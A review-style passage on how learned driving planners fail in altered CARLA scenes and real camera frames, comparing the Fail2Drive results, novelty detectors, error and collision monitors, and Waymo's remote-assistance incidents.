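| Group | What the altered routes contain | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | a fully blocked road, a wall across the road, pedestrians walking along the lane, a pedestrian crossing at a construction site | stop, wait or follow slowly |
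| Avoiding obstacles | unfamiliar objects in the lane, cars parked at odd angles, construction sites with parts missing or replaced | steer round them |
| Braking | animals crossing, pedestrians stepping out from behind unfamiliar objects, a car ahead that brakes without brake lights, an ordinary car that takes the right of way, partly covered stop signs | slow down or stop |
| Distractions | construction sites outside the car's lane, pictures of a child or a red light, objects that leave the lane free, crowds on the pavement | drive on |

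Fail2Drive separates unfamiliarity from difficulty by pairing each altered route with a familiar version, which shows how often the planner would have failed without the change. CARNOVEL, the earlier CARLA test of novelty, had no familiar versions of its tasks, and interPlan's rare scenes are also harder than ordinary ones. TransFuser++ failed on 38.9% of Fail2Drive's altered routes and 21.5% of the familiar ones, so the change accounts for about 17 percentage points of the 38.9%.

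The pairs separate unfamiliarity from difficulty better in some groups than in others. When a crossing deer replaces a crossing pedestrian, the car has to brake in both versions. But the familiar version of the blocked road is an open road with no hazard, so the altered route is harder as well as less familiar. The same is true of the other three types in the behaviour group. Gerstenecker and colleagues could hardly have avoided this for the blocked road, because CARLA's training scenarios only include obstacles that a car can pass.

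Fail2Drive combines the driving score D and the success rate S into one number, their harmonic mean:

combined score = 2 · D · S / (D + S)

A route counts as a success only if the car finishes it without an infraction. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the driving score and the success rate, so it is closer to the lower of the two and is zero if the planner never succeeds. On the familiar routes, TransFuser++ had a driving score of 83.3 and a success rate of 78.5%, which gives a combined score of 80.8. A planner that covered 60% of every route, then hit an obstacle and got stuck, would have a driving score of about 39 under CARLA's older penalty rule and a combined score of zero.

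### How far the scores fell

*AutoAgent0* lists success rates for six of the seven planners and for several newer ones. The last three rows of the table show newer planners.

| Planner | Familiar routes (%) | Altered routes (%) | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1 | 31.4 | 20% |
| UniAD | 36.3 | 27.6 | 24% |
| Orion | 52.0 | 46.0 | 12% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7 | 56.7 | 20% |
| SimLingo | 79.3 | 55.0 | 31% |
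| TransFuser++ | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22% |
| BevAD | 83.3 | 68.7 | 18% |
| TFv6 | 93.3 | 70.7 | 24% |
| BridgeDrive | 95.0 | 75.0 | 21% |

This list omits the seventh planner in the original study, PlanT 2.0, because it is privileged, meaning it is given perfect knowledge of the objects. Success rates fell by an average of 21.3% for the six listed planners and 22.8% for all seven, which implies a fall of about 32% for PlanT 2.0. If so, PlanT 2.0's success rate fell the most despite that knowledge.

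The newer planners succeed more often on the altered routes than the older ones, but their success rate still falls by about a fifth when the scene changes. They seem to drive better in general but to be almost as sensitive to the change.

Gerstenecker and colleagues also break down the combined score by group. For three planners, the table shows the familiar score before the arrow and the altered score after it. The familiar scores are calculated from the altered scores and the reported percentage changes. The last column averages the percentage drops of these three planners and HiP-AD.

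| Group | TransFuser++ | SimLingo | PlanT 2.0 | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 84 → 47 | 87 → 31 | 91 → 37 | 53.6% |
| Avoiding obstacles | 58 → 40 | 68 → 46 | 65 → 36 | 33.6% |
| Braking | 84 → 77 | 78 → 71 | 92 → 87 | 7.2% |
| Distractions | 96 → 94 | 92 → 87 | 96 → 83 | 4.4% |

The averages leave out the three weakest planners because their scores are so low that a difference of a few points becomes a large percentage change. UniAD's score for avoiding obstacles, for example, rose by 84%, but only from about 7 to 13.

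The behaviour group has the largest fall partly because its familiar routes are so easy. On the altered routes, the four planners average 39 in the behaviour group and 41 in the obstacle group, but they already found steering round obstacles hard on the familiar routes.

The planners did much better when the right response was to brake for an obstacle ahead or to ignore something irrelevant, so they can evidently apply some of what they learned to new objects. They often braked for deer and zebras as they did for pedestrians, perhaps because the legs look similar. But TransFuser++ and HiP-AD often misclassified or ignored low or compact animals, such as pigs and crocodiles.

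### A blocked road, a printed wall and a missing sign

In the blocked-road scenario, an obstacle covers the whole width of the road. The simulator removes it after 60 seconds, so a car that stops and waits can still complete the route. The planners already stop at red lights, so this requires no new skill. Yet they mostly kept following the lane, as they would on an open road. TransFuser++ detected the vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive at full speed.

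In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) studied a similar situation in more detail. They parked two cars on either side of a road in CARLA and narrowed the gap between them in steps, from 3.64 metres to zero. The test car is 1.84 metres wide, and they counted gaps of at least 2.30 metres as passable, to leave room for mirrors and a safety margin. The table covers the 12 runs per planner in which the gap was too narrow.

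| Planner | Stopped | Touched the parked cars | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based expert | 12 | 0 | 37.8 |
| TransFuser++ | 12 | 0 | 40.6 |
| HiP-AD | 11 | 1 | 39.2 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 3 | 6 | 44.0 |
| SimLingo | 0 | 12 | 52.2 |

TransFuser++ stopped every time here, so its failure in Fail2Drive depends on details of the scene that neither study isolates. PlanT 2.0 drove through a 2.07-metre gap without contact in its remaining three runs. SimLingo never stopped and earned the highest driving score, because the route completion it gained by pushing past the cars outweighed the collision penalty. Fail2Drive reduces this scoring problem by removing the obstacle after a minute and including the success rate in its score.

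Bulat and colleagues also tested left turns across oncoming traffic. Planners that had reliably stopped at a closed gap still rarely waited for a safe gap between the oncoming cars. Each planner's score was the average of the share of passable situations it got through cleanly and the share of impassable ones in which it stopped. A planner that always stopped would score 0.50, and the best learned planner, TFv6, scored 0.60.

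In Fail2Drive's wall scenario, three of the four walls carry a photograph of a road, and the fourth has a brick texture. The combined score fell from about 100 on the open road to about 0 with the wall in place. The photographs can mislead a camera, but the laser scanner on TransFuser++ measures distance and should detect a flat surface across the road. If the score of about 0 covers all four walls, the planners also failed at the brick wall, which has no picture of a road.

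The construction sites show most clearly what triggers an evasive manoeuvre. CARLA's standard site has a large warning sign and traffic cones. When the researchers removed the sign, TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0, while SimLingo fell only from 76 to 56. When they removed the cones and left the sign, PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0. The lane was still blocked both times. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the planners learned associations such as "a construction sign means a lane change" instead of working out where there is free space.

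PlanT 2.0 also swerved unnecessarily round a mailbox that stood on the centre line without blocking the lane, probably because a cone often stands in that position at a CARLA construction site. The same learned cue can make a planner fail to swerve when it should. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, had already looked for such biases by moving, adding and removing objects in the planner's input, and they argue that the remedy is richer and less biased training data.

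These examples come from only a few routes. The 100 pairs cover 17 scenario types, or about six pairs per type, and a variant such as "sign removed" may have only one or two. A single route can change a type's percentage a lot, so the group averages are more reliable.

### Detecting an obstacle and still driving into it

PlanT 2.0 gets object positions from the simulator, so its failures can't come from missed detections. It still lost 44% of its combined score in the obstacle group and 60% in the behaviour group. On routes with unfamiliar objects in the lane, it scored 11.7, about the same as SimLingo (11.9) and HiP-AD (11.4), which had to find the objects with cameras. TransFuser++ scored 22.8.

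The blocked road provides the more direct evidence. TransFuser++ marks detected objects with boxes, so researchers can compare what it detected with what it planned. On the blocked road, it detected the vehicle but planned to drive into it. Detection errors can also be harmless. When a parked car stood at an odd angle, TransFuser++ often drew the box at the usual angle but still drove around the car.

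Perception does cause some failures. TransFuser++ drew no box around one large unfamiliar obstacle, although it was plainly visible in the laser scan. SimLingo, which describes its next action in words before planning a path, did especially badly with pedestrians walking along the lane. Its score dropped from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87% of runs. It often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there. *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested SimLingo with and without this language step on an ordinary CARLA benchmark. The language step improved driving on 14.5% of routes and made it worse on 23.6%.

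The gains from *AutoAgent0*'s runtime checks suggest the main problem in each group. Correcting the list of detected objects helped most with missed pedestrians and animals, which belong to the braking group. Adding manoeuvres, such as waiting or driving round, helped most in the behaviour group. In the obstacle group, the car often avoided a collision but then stopped permanently because it found no acceptable way past.

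Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, tested detection and action separately in one planner, Alpamayo-1.5, an NVIDIA model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. They used Fail2Drive's tools to build pairs of scenes, one with a stationary obstacle 8 to 30 metres ahead and one without. A simple classifier detected the obstacle from the model's internal encoding of the images with an AUROC of 99.8%, yet 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the space the obstacle occupied.

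The planner relied mainly on the car's recent speed. In 273 recorded real-world scenes with a stationary object ahead, the distance it planned to travel had a correlation of 0.65 with the car's speed and 0.01 with the distance to the object. The model's written explanations also had little effect on its plan. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways, the share of explanations that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

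The researchers then tested whether the model could brake. Alpamayo-1.5 generates paths by flow matching, and at each step they used the obstacle's exact position to nudge the path towards stopping short of it. The share of paths entering the obstacle's space fell from 58.1% to 14.5%, and all the remaining cases were at 8 metres, where the car had no room to stop. In 24 closed-loop scenes that required braking for a stopped vehicle, collisions fell from 13 to none. The model could therefore encode the hazard and produce a safe path, but its encoding of the hazard had too little influence on the path it generated.

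Cercola and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier's ability to find the obstacle doesn't prove that the planner uses the same information. They also tried replacing the exact position with an estimate from the model's own encoding. At new sites in CARLA, this cut the share of paths entering the obstacle's space from 65.0% to 11.7%, but it failed in a second simulator with more realistic images. Even after they refitted it there, the estimate distinguished vehicles from empty road better than stopped vehicles from moving ones. The near-perfect AUROC in matched scenes was therefore a poor guide to whether the signal could be used to decide when to brake.

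### Training on the planner's own mistakes

The planners may fail because their training data contain few dangerous moments. Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026), in *RoG-DAgger*, found that SimLingo often came within two seconds of a collision in closed-loop driving, but that its training data had few such moments. They continued its training with a version of DAgger in which SimLingo drives and a rule-based expert takes over after an infraction or just before a collision becomes unavoidable.

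About 30% of the plans the expert proposed before a collision would still have led to one, because it could only brake along a fixed route. Zhong and colleagues therefore let it shift its path sideways as well, simulated each option a short way ahead, and kept only those that avoided the collision. They also limited the expert to what SimLingo's camera could see, so that SimLingo wouldn't learn to respond to objects it couldn't see.

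The additional training used ordinary CARLA routes, not Fail2Drive's, and raised SimLingo's success rate on the altered Fail2Drive routes from 55% to 66%. The gain is sizeable for a method that needs no information about the new scenes, but the success rate is still below the 79% that the original planner achieved on the benchmark's familiar routes.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Fail2Drive shows that planners act badly in altered scenes, but it did not test whether a novelty detector's score would rise there. *AutoAgent0* partly fills this gap with runs on 80 of the pairs. One method it compares watches for anomalies and, when it finds one, asks a language model whether to drive on or stop in a safe area. Adding this method to the SparseDriveV2 planner lowered the success rate from 75.0% to 52.5% on the familiar routes and from 52.5% to 45.0% on the altered ones. With a larger choice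 of manoeuvres, the rates were 62.5% and 60.0%. The method therefore did better than the planner alone only on the altered routes, and only with the larger choice of manoeuvres. The comparison does not report how accurately the method recognised the altered routes.

The rule-based reference planner scores 94.6 on Fail2Drive, far above every learned planner. Gerstenecker and colleagues built it by extending an existing expert to solve these specific scenarios, and it has access to the simulator's true state. Its score therefore shows that nearly all the routes are solvable, but not how well the rules would handle a scene their designers hadn't thought of.

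Bulat and colleagues ran the same extended expert on new scenes in which a vending machine stuck out into the lane by varying amounts. The expert hit the machine in every run, although there was always room to pass. Across their tests it made the right decision more often than any learned planner (0.74 against 0.60 for TFv6), so rules still helped, but by much less than one would expect from the score of 94.6. They also point out that using the expert to check whether a scene is solvable would have wrongly labelled all the vending-machine scenes as blocked.

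All the scenes are simulated. Gerstenecker and colleagues argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads.

### The same question on real camera images

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, applied a similar idea to real recordings. They tested six released planners, including SimLingo and Alpamayo-1.5, on frames with a pedestrian near the car's path. For each frame they made two altered versions:

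1. They erased the pedestrian and filled in the background.
2. They darkened and tinted the image to look like night, leaving the pedestrian in place.

An independent detector found the pedestrian in 100% of the original images, 8.5% of the erased ones and 90% of the darkened ones. The researchers then compared the planned paths over 2.5 seconds:

F = average distance between the original plan and the plan without the pedestrian

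I = average distance between the original plan and the plan for the darkened image

A planner that pays attention to the right things should have a large F when the pedestrian is in the way. Its I should be small, because the correct path doesn't depend on the lighting. But F only measures how far the plan moves, even if it moves towards the pedestrian. Yang and colleagues therefore counted a response as avoidance only if the plan moved by at least half a metre and gained at least half a metre of clearance.

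The test compared plans made with and without a pedestrian in 246 scenes from Singapore. The recorded car was standing still in most of them, so the planners were also tested with a supplied speed of 4 or 8 metres per second. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where that person would be. The planners genuinely avoided the pedestrian in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). This result may understate what they can do, because images from a mostly stationary car may not have matched the supplied speed.

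The table uses a separate set of real frames from Boston and Singapore. The safety gain measures how much safer the plan is when the pedestrian is visible, on a scale from −1 to 1. The collision columns give the percentage of plans at 8 metres per second that hit the pedestrian's recorded position, first with the pedestrian visible and then erased from the image.

| Planner | Planned distance relative to human | Safety gain | F ÷ I | Collisions, visible | Collisions, erased |
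|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 9.9 | 10.7 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | 0.23 | 40.5 | 36.6 |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 32.1 | 29.8 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 11.2 | 11.2 |

The recorded human paths had a safety gain of 0.57. Erasing the pedestrian hardly changed how often any planner would have hit that person. DiffusionDrive collided rarely because it planned to travel only half as far as a human did, and SimLingo collided most because it planned to travel more than twice as far. Changing the lighting moved every planner's path two to four times as far as erasing the pedestrian did.

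Yang and colleagues also wrote down seven predictions from the Boston frames before testing them on Singapore. Four held, including the ranking of the planners by planned distance and the finding that lighting affects the planners more than the pedestrian does. The exact values often differed between the two cities. The planners' ranks on two standard benchmarks correlated only weakly (0.43 at most) with how well they kept clear of pedestrians in the Singapore scenes.

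Both studies find that planners can score well on a benchmark and still respond weakly to the object that matters. In Fail2Drive, planners respond to cones and signs instead of the blocked lane, and in the real frames, their paths depend more on lighting than on a person. SimLingo does badly with pedestrians in both studies, but it trained only in CARLA, so its results on real images also reflect the change from simulation to reality. Alpamayo-1.5 trained on real driving and hardly reacted to pedestrians either, which fits what Cercola and colleagues found with stationary obstacles.

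Fail2Drive's planners lost only 7% of their score when they had to brake for unfamiliar objects, which suggests that they do respond to things in front of them. But in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, the typical plan neither slowed nor turned for a pedestrian. This could be because Yang and colleagues tested in open loop, where a planner that reacts late gets no chance to brake as it comes closer. However, repeated planning often didn't prevent a collision when Cercola and colleagues placed a reconstructed vehicle 40 metres ahead of Alpamayo-1.5. The planner had a frontal collision in about four out of five runs, compared with one in four without the vehicle.

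## Is noticing novelty easier than acting safely on it?

Alpamayo-1.5 encoded a stationary obstacle almost perfectly, yet most of its planned paths ran into it. This result concerns the gap between seeing a hazard and responding to it rather than novelty, because a stopped car is an ordinary object. The claim about novelty is that, with the same training data, engineers can more easily build a monitor that flags most out-of-distribution scenes with few false alarms than a planner that recovers in most of them.

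### The argument for the claim

A novelty detector needs only a model of familiar data, which can be built from recordings of ordinary driving. It gives a high score to any scene that is improbable under that model, whatever the reason. A planner has to output a path, and the right path depends on what has changed. In Fail2Drive, the car should wait at a blocked road, steer round a construction site with missing cones and drive past a picture of a child. A detector can give all three scenes the same high score, but the planner has to respond differently to each, and its recordings contain no example of a driver facing any of them.

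Training more models on the same recordings doesn't add the examples they lack. The ensemble of models in robust imitative planning can still agree on a wrong path, which keeps its novelty score low. The argument that noticing novelty is easier than acting safely on it therefore works better for detectors that estimate how common a scene is, as REDOUBT does, than for ensembles.

Whether acting safely is harder than noticing novelty also depends on what a car can do after an alarm. If stopping were safe everywhere, the car could stop whenever it noticed an unfamiliar scene, and acting would be no harder than noticing. Acting is harder only where stopping is dangerous or the car has to keep moving.

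### Objections to the claim

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, dispute the argument's assumption that familiar data alone determines what is unfamiliar. They cite a finding that new images can almost never be made by blending a model's training images, and that this is usually true even of ordinary test images. Every scene is therefore new in some respect, and a detector has to ignore most of the differences. It should ignore a van in an unfamiliar colour but flag a construction site without its cones, at least if the planner relies on cones. Telling these cases apart takes knowledge of driving or of the planner, which a detector supposedly doesn't need.

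Detectors also perform poorly in practice. Even REDOUBT, the best of the eight tested on nuPlan, missed more than half of the rare scenes at a threshold that raised false alarms in 5% of the familiar ones.

Detection rates can't be compared directly with planners' success rates. REDOUBT caught 38.5% of rare scenes in reactive traffic, and TransFuser++ completed 61.1% of Fail2Drive's altered routes without an infraction, but this doesn't show that acting safely is easier than noticing novelty. A detector can catch any share of novel scenes if its threshold is low enough, and a planner's success rate depends on how hard the routes are.

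A fair comparison would run one planner twice on the same routes, with a fallback such as stopping. A real detector would trigger the fallback in one run, and the researchers' own labels, which amount to perfect detection, would trigger it in the other. The difference in results would show how much imperfect detection hurts performance. The infractions and abandoned routes that remained with perfect detection would show how hard it is to act safely. Fail2Drive's paired routes already provide the labels, but neither Gerstenecker and colleagues nor *AutoAgent0* reports this comparison.

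Some unfamiliar scenes require only braking. The planners tested in Fail2Drive braked almost as well for new hazards, such as animals, as for familiar ones. If a planner brakes for a deer because it looks like a pedestrian, it has acted safely, but there is no sign that it registered the deer as new. In such scenes, acting safely may well be easier than noticing novelty. Noticing is more likely to be the easier part with blocked roads and unfamiliar obstacles, where the same planners did much worse.

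### A novel scene, a planner error and a harmful outcome

The question is hard to answer partly because studies of detection often merge three targets that can each occur without the other two: a novel scene, which is unlike the training data; a planner error, which is an unacceptable plan; and a harmful outcome on the road, such as a collision.

| Example | Novel scene | Planner error | Harmful outcome |
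|---|---|---|---|
| The car brakes for a zebra as it would for a pedestrian | yes | no | no |
| The car turns left too early at a familiar junction, and the oncoming driver brakes in time | no | yes | no |
| Another driver runs a red light at a familiar junction and hits the car | no | no | yes |
| The car drives into a wall that carries a photograph of a road | yes | yes | yes |

Guérin and colleagues argue that a monitor should target the model's errors. They define the scope of a model f as the inputs on which its output is correct:

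scope of f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

A perfect monitor would reject every input that the model gets wrong. A perfect novelty detector would reject every input from outside the training distribution, whichever model the engineers had trained. It would therefore reject unfamiliar inputs even when the model handles them correctly, which makes the system less useful, and it would accept familiar inputs even when the model gets them wrong.

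In one of their examples, a network sorts small photographs into ten categories. Its accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38% as they raised the brightness in steps. The network would make about 63 errors on 1,000 photographs at the lowest brightness and 196 on 1,000 at the next level. A perfect detector of unusual brightness would reject the whole second group, which would remove 76% of the total errors but also 804 correct answers.

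Guérin and colleagues then tested six monitors on image classifiers rather than planners, using two types of network and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. They concluded that very good results at detecting novelty can give a false impression of safety, and can't be used to tell which monitor is best at catching errors.

In Fail2Drive, TransFuser++ failed on 21.5% of the familiar routes and 38.9% of the altered ones. Suppose a perfect novelty detector monitored 100 routes of each kind, flagging all the altered routes and none of the familiar ones. It would catch about 39 of the 60 failures, and about 61 of its 100 alarms would be on routes the planner could have completed. Its AUROC would be 100% for separating altered routes from familiar ones, but only about 60% for separating failures from successes. A more severe shift would narrow this gap. On CARNOVEL's roundabouts, where most planners trained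 in Town 1 nearly always failed, flagging novelty would be nearly the same as flagging errors.

Applying the idea to planners takes care because a scene rarely has a single correct path. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on vision-based landing, uses a looser definition, in which the scope covers inputs where the model is acceptably accurate or "safe". For a planner, someone has to decide what is acceptable. Many researchers use the distance from the human path, but Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) point out in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* that merging left and merging right can be equally far from that path, even if one is safe and the other hits a car in the next lane. Errors are a better target for a monitor than novelty, but only if the definition of an error reflects the harm it could cause.

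### Does uncertainty predict harm?

Aich and colleagues wanted to predict closed-loop driving from open-loop tests, which are cheaper and safer to run. Their metric gives more weight to errors made when the planner is uncertain:

UWE = Σₜ βₜ · average over all frames of (u^γ · errorₜ)

UWE stands for uncertainty-weighted error. Each error compares the planner's output with the expert's, for example in steering, and t indexes the types of error. The uncertainty u is the variance of the planner's output over several runs with Monte Carlo dropout, a substitute for an ensemble that takes less compute. β and γ are the weights on each type of error and on the uncertainty.

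Suppose two planners are tested on an empty road, where u is 0.1, and at a busy junction, where u is 0.9. Planner A has an error of 0.4 on the road and 0.2 at the junction, and planner B has the reverse. Both have an average error of 0.3. With γ = 1, the weighted error is 0.11 for A and 0.19 for B, because B's larger error comes at the junction.

Aich and colleagues tested the metric on 82 planners of varying quality. They made these by training versions of the CARLA planner TransFuser with different image networks, with and without laser scans, and saving them at several stages of training. In some versions, they also switched off 10% to 30% of the network at random. They ran all 82 planners in closed loop on Longest6 and measured how strongly each open-loop metric correlated with the driving score.

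The new metric had a correlation of 0.69 with driving score, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier metric, a reported relative improvement of over 13%. Based on the squared correlations, the new metric accounts for about 48% of the variation in driving score, compared with 37% for the earlier one. When Aich and colleagues measured uncertainty with an ensemble instead of dropout, the correlation rose to 0.80.

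This is good evidence that errors at uncertain moments matter more for driving, but weaker evidence that uncertainty can warn of a crash. The metric ranks whole planners and needs the expert's action for every frame, so a car can't compute it while driving. The planners were also variants of one design, some deliberately degraded, and planners that all drive well may be harder to rank. Aich and colleagues don't describe using a separate set of planners to choose the weights β, so the result may be slightly optimistic.

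One of their checks suggests that the uncertainty mostly marks difficult moments. They weighted every planner's errors by the uncertainty of a single fully trained model, and the correlation was 0.73, slightly higher than when each planner used its own uncertainty. If the uncertainty mainly captured what a particular planner had failed to learn, using another model's uncertainty should have made the metric worse. A difficult moment, such as one at a crowded junction, need not be novel.

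The results on small robot vehicles were mixed. In short tests with traffic lights and toys crossing the path, weighting the errors by uncertainty gave the highest correlations. On longer outdoor routes, the plain error in steering and speed correlated better with the driving score than the weighted error.

EnDfuser shows the limits of using uncertainty to warn of collisions, since most of its collisions probably happened outside its 100 most uncertain moments. The planner with the largest errors at uncertain moments may drive worst overall, even if high uncertainty doesn't precede many of its crashes.

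### Predicting collisions directly

*CATPlan* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a small network to predict collisions instead of measuring uncertainty. The network takes an existing planner's internal encodings of the planned path and of other road users as input. Its training label is whether the planned path comes within a safety distance of another road user's recorded position. Like REDOUBT's second module, it learns to predict a problem with the plan, but it learns from recorded movements and ignores the edge of the road.

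CATPlan was tested on nuScenes recordings with two planners, VAD and UniAD. It was also tested in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that renders realistic images from recorded drives and puts another vehicle in the car's way. In the table, recall is the share of collisions that raise an alarm, and precision is the share of alarms that are correct. The baseline compares the planned path with the planner's forecast of where other road users will go. All figures are percentages.

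| Test | Plans labelled as collisions | CATPlan AUROC | CATPlan precision at 50% recall | Baseline precision at 50% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, VAD | 6.2 | 92.2 | 45.6 | 7.2 |
| nuScenes, UniAD | 8.0 | 80.3 | 31.3 | 7.5 |
| NeuroNCAP | 46 | 70.6 | 67.5 | 49.8 |

CATPlan's main result, catching 50% of collisions at 45.6% precision, is for plans made by VAD. Of 1,000 VAD plans, about 62 would lead to collisions. CATPlan would catch 31 of them and raise 37 false alarms. For 1,000 UniAD plans, it would catch 40 of 80 collisions and raise 88 false alarms.

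CATPlan's precision is higher on NeuroNCAP only because collisions are so common there. Random alarms would be right 46% of the time, so CATPlan is about 1.5 times as precise as chance. With VAD on nuScenes, it is more than seven times as precise as chance. However, the nuScenes "collisions" are plans that passed too close to a recorded vehicle or pedestrian, not actual crashes.

CATPlan depends on the planner's perception. In one NeuroNCAP scene, UniAD failed to detect a bus in front of the car, so CATPlan received no encoding of the bus and raised no alarm. In another, UniAD detected a vehicle coming from the side but still planned to drive straight on, and CATPlan correctly predicted the collision. Such a collision predictor can help when the planner responds badly to an object it has detected, but not when it fails to detect the object.

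CATPlan also has trouble with unfamiliar scenes. Its results on NeuroNCAP were nearly perfect when Xiong and colleagues allowed training and test data from the same recorded sequence, but the figures in the table come from new sequences. On nuScenes, with UniAD, average precision was 65.6% on data held back from the training recordings and 36.7% on the test recordings. Xiong and colleagues attribute this drop mainly to differences between sequences. A model that learns to predict harm in familiar scenes can therefore fail in new ones for the same reason a planner does, so predicting harm may be just as hard as planning well, though it is more useful than noticing novelty.

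Xiong and colleagues suggest that a car could respond to an alarm with an emergency manoeuvre or by switching to driver assistance, but they did not test either response.

### Stopping and asking a human

An alarm helps only if the car has a safe response to it. Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers specify what the system should do immediately after a monitor raises an alert, how to assess the alert and how to correct its cause. Autonomous vehicles generally stop and ask for remote assistance when they are unsure what to do, according to Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University (Fortune, 2025).

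Companies also need a plan for when no remote assistant answers. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven US companies, describes cars that typically pull off to the side of the road if they can't reach an assistant in time. This works only if the car can find a safe place to stop without help. A car that stops in a traffic lane or junction can block others or cause a crash. CARLA and nuPlan penalise a stopped car for its own lack of progress, but they don't measure how much it delays an ambulance behind it.

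Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its remote assistants answer questions from the cars but don't drive them. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a human. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that the answers were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended its service in the area.

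The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports in its account of a March 2026 public hearing that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand in at least 63 cases, and that at least three cars obstructed emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

The number of stalled cars is less certain. SFCTA gives a figure of over 1,500, but Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that the company had only a little over 800 cars in the Bay Area. The SFCTA figure probably counts stops, since GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, mentions almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer.

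The incident is weak evidence about novelty detectors, because Waymo had already written a rule for dark signals and doesn't explain how a car decides when to ask for help. It is much better evidence about asking for help by default. A small remote team can handle requests that come at different times, but a power cut affects many cars at once, and cars with the same software are likely to be unsure about the same things.

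Suppose, using invented rates, that an assistant needs one minute per request and each of 3,000 cars asks for help once every two hours. That makes 25 requests a minute, which 70 assistants can handle. If a power cut leads 800 of the cars to ask every ten minutes, the total rises to about 98 a minute, and the queue initially grows by 28 cars a minute. A detector with an acceptable false alarm rate for one car could therefore still overwhelm the assistants when many cars meet the same change at once.

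Stopped cars can also make things worse for each other. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. Someone may have to move certain cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats every car separately.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This improves how they act without requiring better detection of unfamiliar scenes. Koopman called the incident an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules to ensure backup remote staff for such emergencies. Outsiders can't easily judge how many staff would be enough, because all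 seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their cars request help.

A prompt answer from a remote assistant can also be wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), concerns a Waymo car in Austin on 12 January 2026. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), the car stopped for the bus, but other vehicles went past it. The car then asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant said no, and the car passed the bus. A cautious design would require the car to stop and ask, as it did, but the human's answer led to the illegal manoeuvre. All seven companies later assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice,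 and the office's report cites this incident as a reason to doubt them.

Asking also requires the car to recognise that something is wrong. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways after further incidents, including one in which three cars entered a closed construction area on U.S. Route 101. The department said the new incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action for similar ones in May.
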